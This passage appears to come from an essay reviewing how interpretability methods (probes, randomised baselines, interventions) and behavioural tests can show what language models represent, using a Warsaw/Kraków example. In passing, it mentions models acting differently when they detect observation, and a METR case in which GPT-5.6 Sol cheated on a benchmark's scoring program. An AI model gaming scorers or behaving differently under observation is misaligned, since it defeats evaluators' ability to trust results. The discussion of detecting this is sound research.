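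is the estimated probability of so good a result when nothing relevant has been learned. With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One of the paper's own tests used probes to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones by reading BERT's activations. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their results on the trained network differ detectably from their results on copies with random weights. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn from its labels which words are favourable.

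Another test used a small Pythia model and the place names that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. The researchers kept the model's initial token vectors but randomised the layers after them. The initial vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

The trained layers added geographic information, but much of the map was already present in the starting vectors, before the model had processed any context. Training also shaped those vectors, though their part of the map resembles the rough maps that researchers have recovered from word counts. The model was also far smaller than the largest Llama 2 model that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, and later layers may contribute more in the larger model.

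Interventions have a different weakness, which the paper demonstrates with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches B off finds that A explains the output perfectly, and someone who switches A off finds the same for B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. A better test is to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which B alone can't explain, and the corresponding test on B rules out A alone.

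A language model might likewise have two routes to "Warsaw", one through a state that represents Poland's capital and another through a habit of completing a familiar phrase. Switching off either route alone would leave the answer unchanged. One group of researchers could then report that the model relies on a fact about Poland, and another, with equally good evidence, that it relies on a phrase. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. It adds that more varied interventions can rule some out, but that nobody knows in advance which interventions a large network will require.

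### Whether internal findings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes are not precise enough to show that a model has beliefs. They share Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that a probe for truth might detect something else, such as what experts widely believe. But their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer designing a bridge might assume that every lorry will carry the maximum load without believing it.

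An accepted claim can guide what a system does, fit with its other claims and apply across many subjects, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. Friedman and Duede say that one can tell belief from acceptance only by observing behaviour in different contexts. Beliefs respond to evidence but not to the stakes, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. The engineer, for example, would drop her assumption if offered a bet on the weight of the next lorry.

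Friedman and Duede compare this with an argument from neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute to flight. For language models, they suggest varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation.

Geng and colleagues asked models about political and moral questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them make related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Researchers can report these shifts, and take them into account when they deploy a model, without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

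The argument is convincing against anyone who relies on one probe and one set of labels. It is a weaker reason to put behaviour first, because researchers can also take internal readings in many contexts. The studies of role-play and implanted facts did this when they compared probe scores with models' answers under challenge. Behaviour can also mislead, since Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. In that case, internal evidence may be the best available. They see a role for mechanistic research but doubt that it can be the main part of the explanation.

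### What each method could show about "Warsaw"

Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków after the model was last trained. Researchers give the model the official announcement and ten old web pages that name Warsaw as the capital. They also connect it to a program that books train tickets. The table lists results that would favour the view that the model represents the world, and ways to explain the same results if it represents text.

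| Method | Result that would favour a world target | Explanation with a text target |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model answers "Kraków", which matches an up-to-date key | Later texts usually repeat official announcements |
| Varied behaviour | It books a ticket to Kraków for a visit to parliament, but predicts that most old pages will say "Warsaw" | It has learned how well-informed people write and act |
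| Probe | One state changes from Warsaw to Kraków, while another still indicates what most pages say | The state that changes represents what official sources say |
| Intervention | Changing the first of these states back to Warsaw changes the booking but not the prediction about old pages | A state for what official sources say could also guide bookings |

The benchmark result is the weakest evidence, because a model could get it by copying the announcement. The other three would be good evidence that the model doesn't simply follow the most common wording. The intervention would also show that the state affects what the model does, which the booking and the probe can't. But all four results are compatible with the model's target being a narrower class of texts, such as official ones.

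Researchers could narrow the choice by making the announcement false and including timetables and addresses from which the model could infer that it is false. Even then, the results would show only what the state tracks and what it affects. Identifying what the state represents also requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

Chalmers describes two kinds of principle used in theories of what a system's states represent. Information principles, such as Dretske's, tie a state's content to what the state correlates with. A simple version favours the view that a model's state represents text about Poland rather than Poland itself, because facts about the country reach the model only through text. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do, which favours Poland itself if the state guides journeys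 there. Chalmers reports that few people expect either kind of principle to be enough by itself, and that theories increasingly combine them.

Other theories require evidence that neither benchmark scores nor activations provide. Shea's account requires the history of the model's training. Dennett's approach doesn't require this history, but it does require a judgement about which description of the model best predicts its behaviour.

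Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment provides a more general argument that neither benchmark scores nor mechanistic evidence can alone show what a model's states are about. Suppose Twin Earth has a country and city just like Poland and Warsaw, and people there have written exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts in the same way would have the same scores and activations as the one on Earth. If Putnam was right that reference depends on a speaker's surroundings, the two models' states could still be about different cities.

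Chalmers suggests that researchers could include facts about the surroundings when they interpret a model, or settle for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The log might then say "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Narrow content may well be enough to predict what a model will do. But researchers would still have to decide whether the content is about text or the world, because "the city where Poland's parliament meets" and "the name that usually follows this phrase" are both narrow descriptions. Chalmers says it is tricky to determine whether language models' attitudes are about words or the world, though he thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

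### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The simplest way to combine the methods is to check one with the other. Researchers already do this when they follow a probe with an intervention, as in the Othello experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes adding comparisons with randomised networks and a measure of uncertainty. These additions often take little extra work because researchers can reuse recorded activations. These checks would remove many false findings, but they don't help researchers choose between targets that predict the same results.

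Smolin and Wilder's method could let researchers combine behavioural and mechanistic evidence more closely. They could infer a model's degree of belief from its answers and decisions, then train a probe to predict that number from the activations. The probe's labels would come from the model's behaviour, so the probe couldn't learn labellers' mistakes about what is true.

Researchers could then change the state the probe found and check whether all 16 responses shifted as a single belief would predict. If the stated probabilities changed but the bets did not, the state would probably be specific to one way of answering rather than a belief. Varying the stakes, as Friedman and Duede recommend, would test whether the model accepts the claim without believing it.

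This design risks circularity. A probe trained to match behaviour will agree with it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Researchers would have to test the probe on kinds of decision they hadn't used to train it. They would also need several copies of the model trained from different starting points, since Žliobaitė's argument applies to probes as much as to thermometers. If probes on equally accurate copies gave systematically different readings, it would be unclear what any of them measured.

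Internal evidence could also improve benchmarks. METR had to decide how to treat runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and some cheating may be hard to recognise from the output alone. If a model's activations showed that it was working out how the scoring program would mark its answer rather than how to do the task, researchers would have reason to examine that run more closely. They would first have to check that such activations reliably indicate cheating, using runs where they already knew what the model had done.

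Combining benchmark scores with mechanistic evidence would be most informative when the two disagree. Suppose Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. A model answers "Kraków" on an updated benchmark, but the internal state that guides its travel bookings still indicates Warsaw. The score suggests that the model has learned about the move, whereas the internal evidence suggests that it has learned only a new answer to a familiar question. Researchers could test this by asking the model to arrange a visit to the Polish parliament and checking which city it books.
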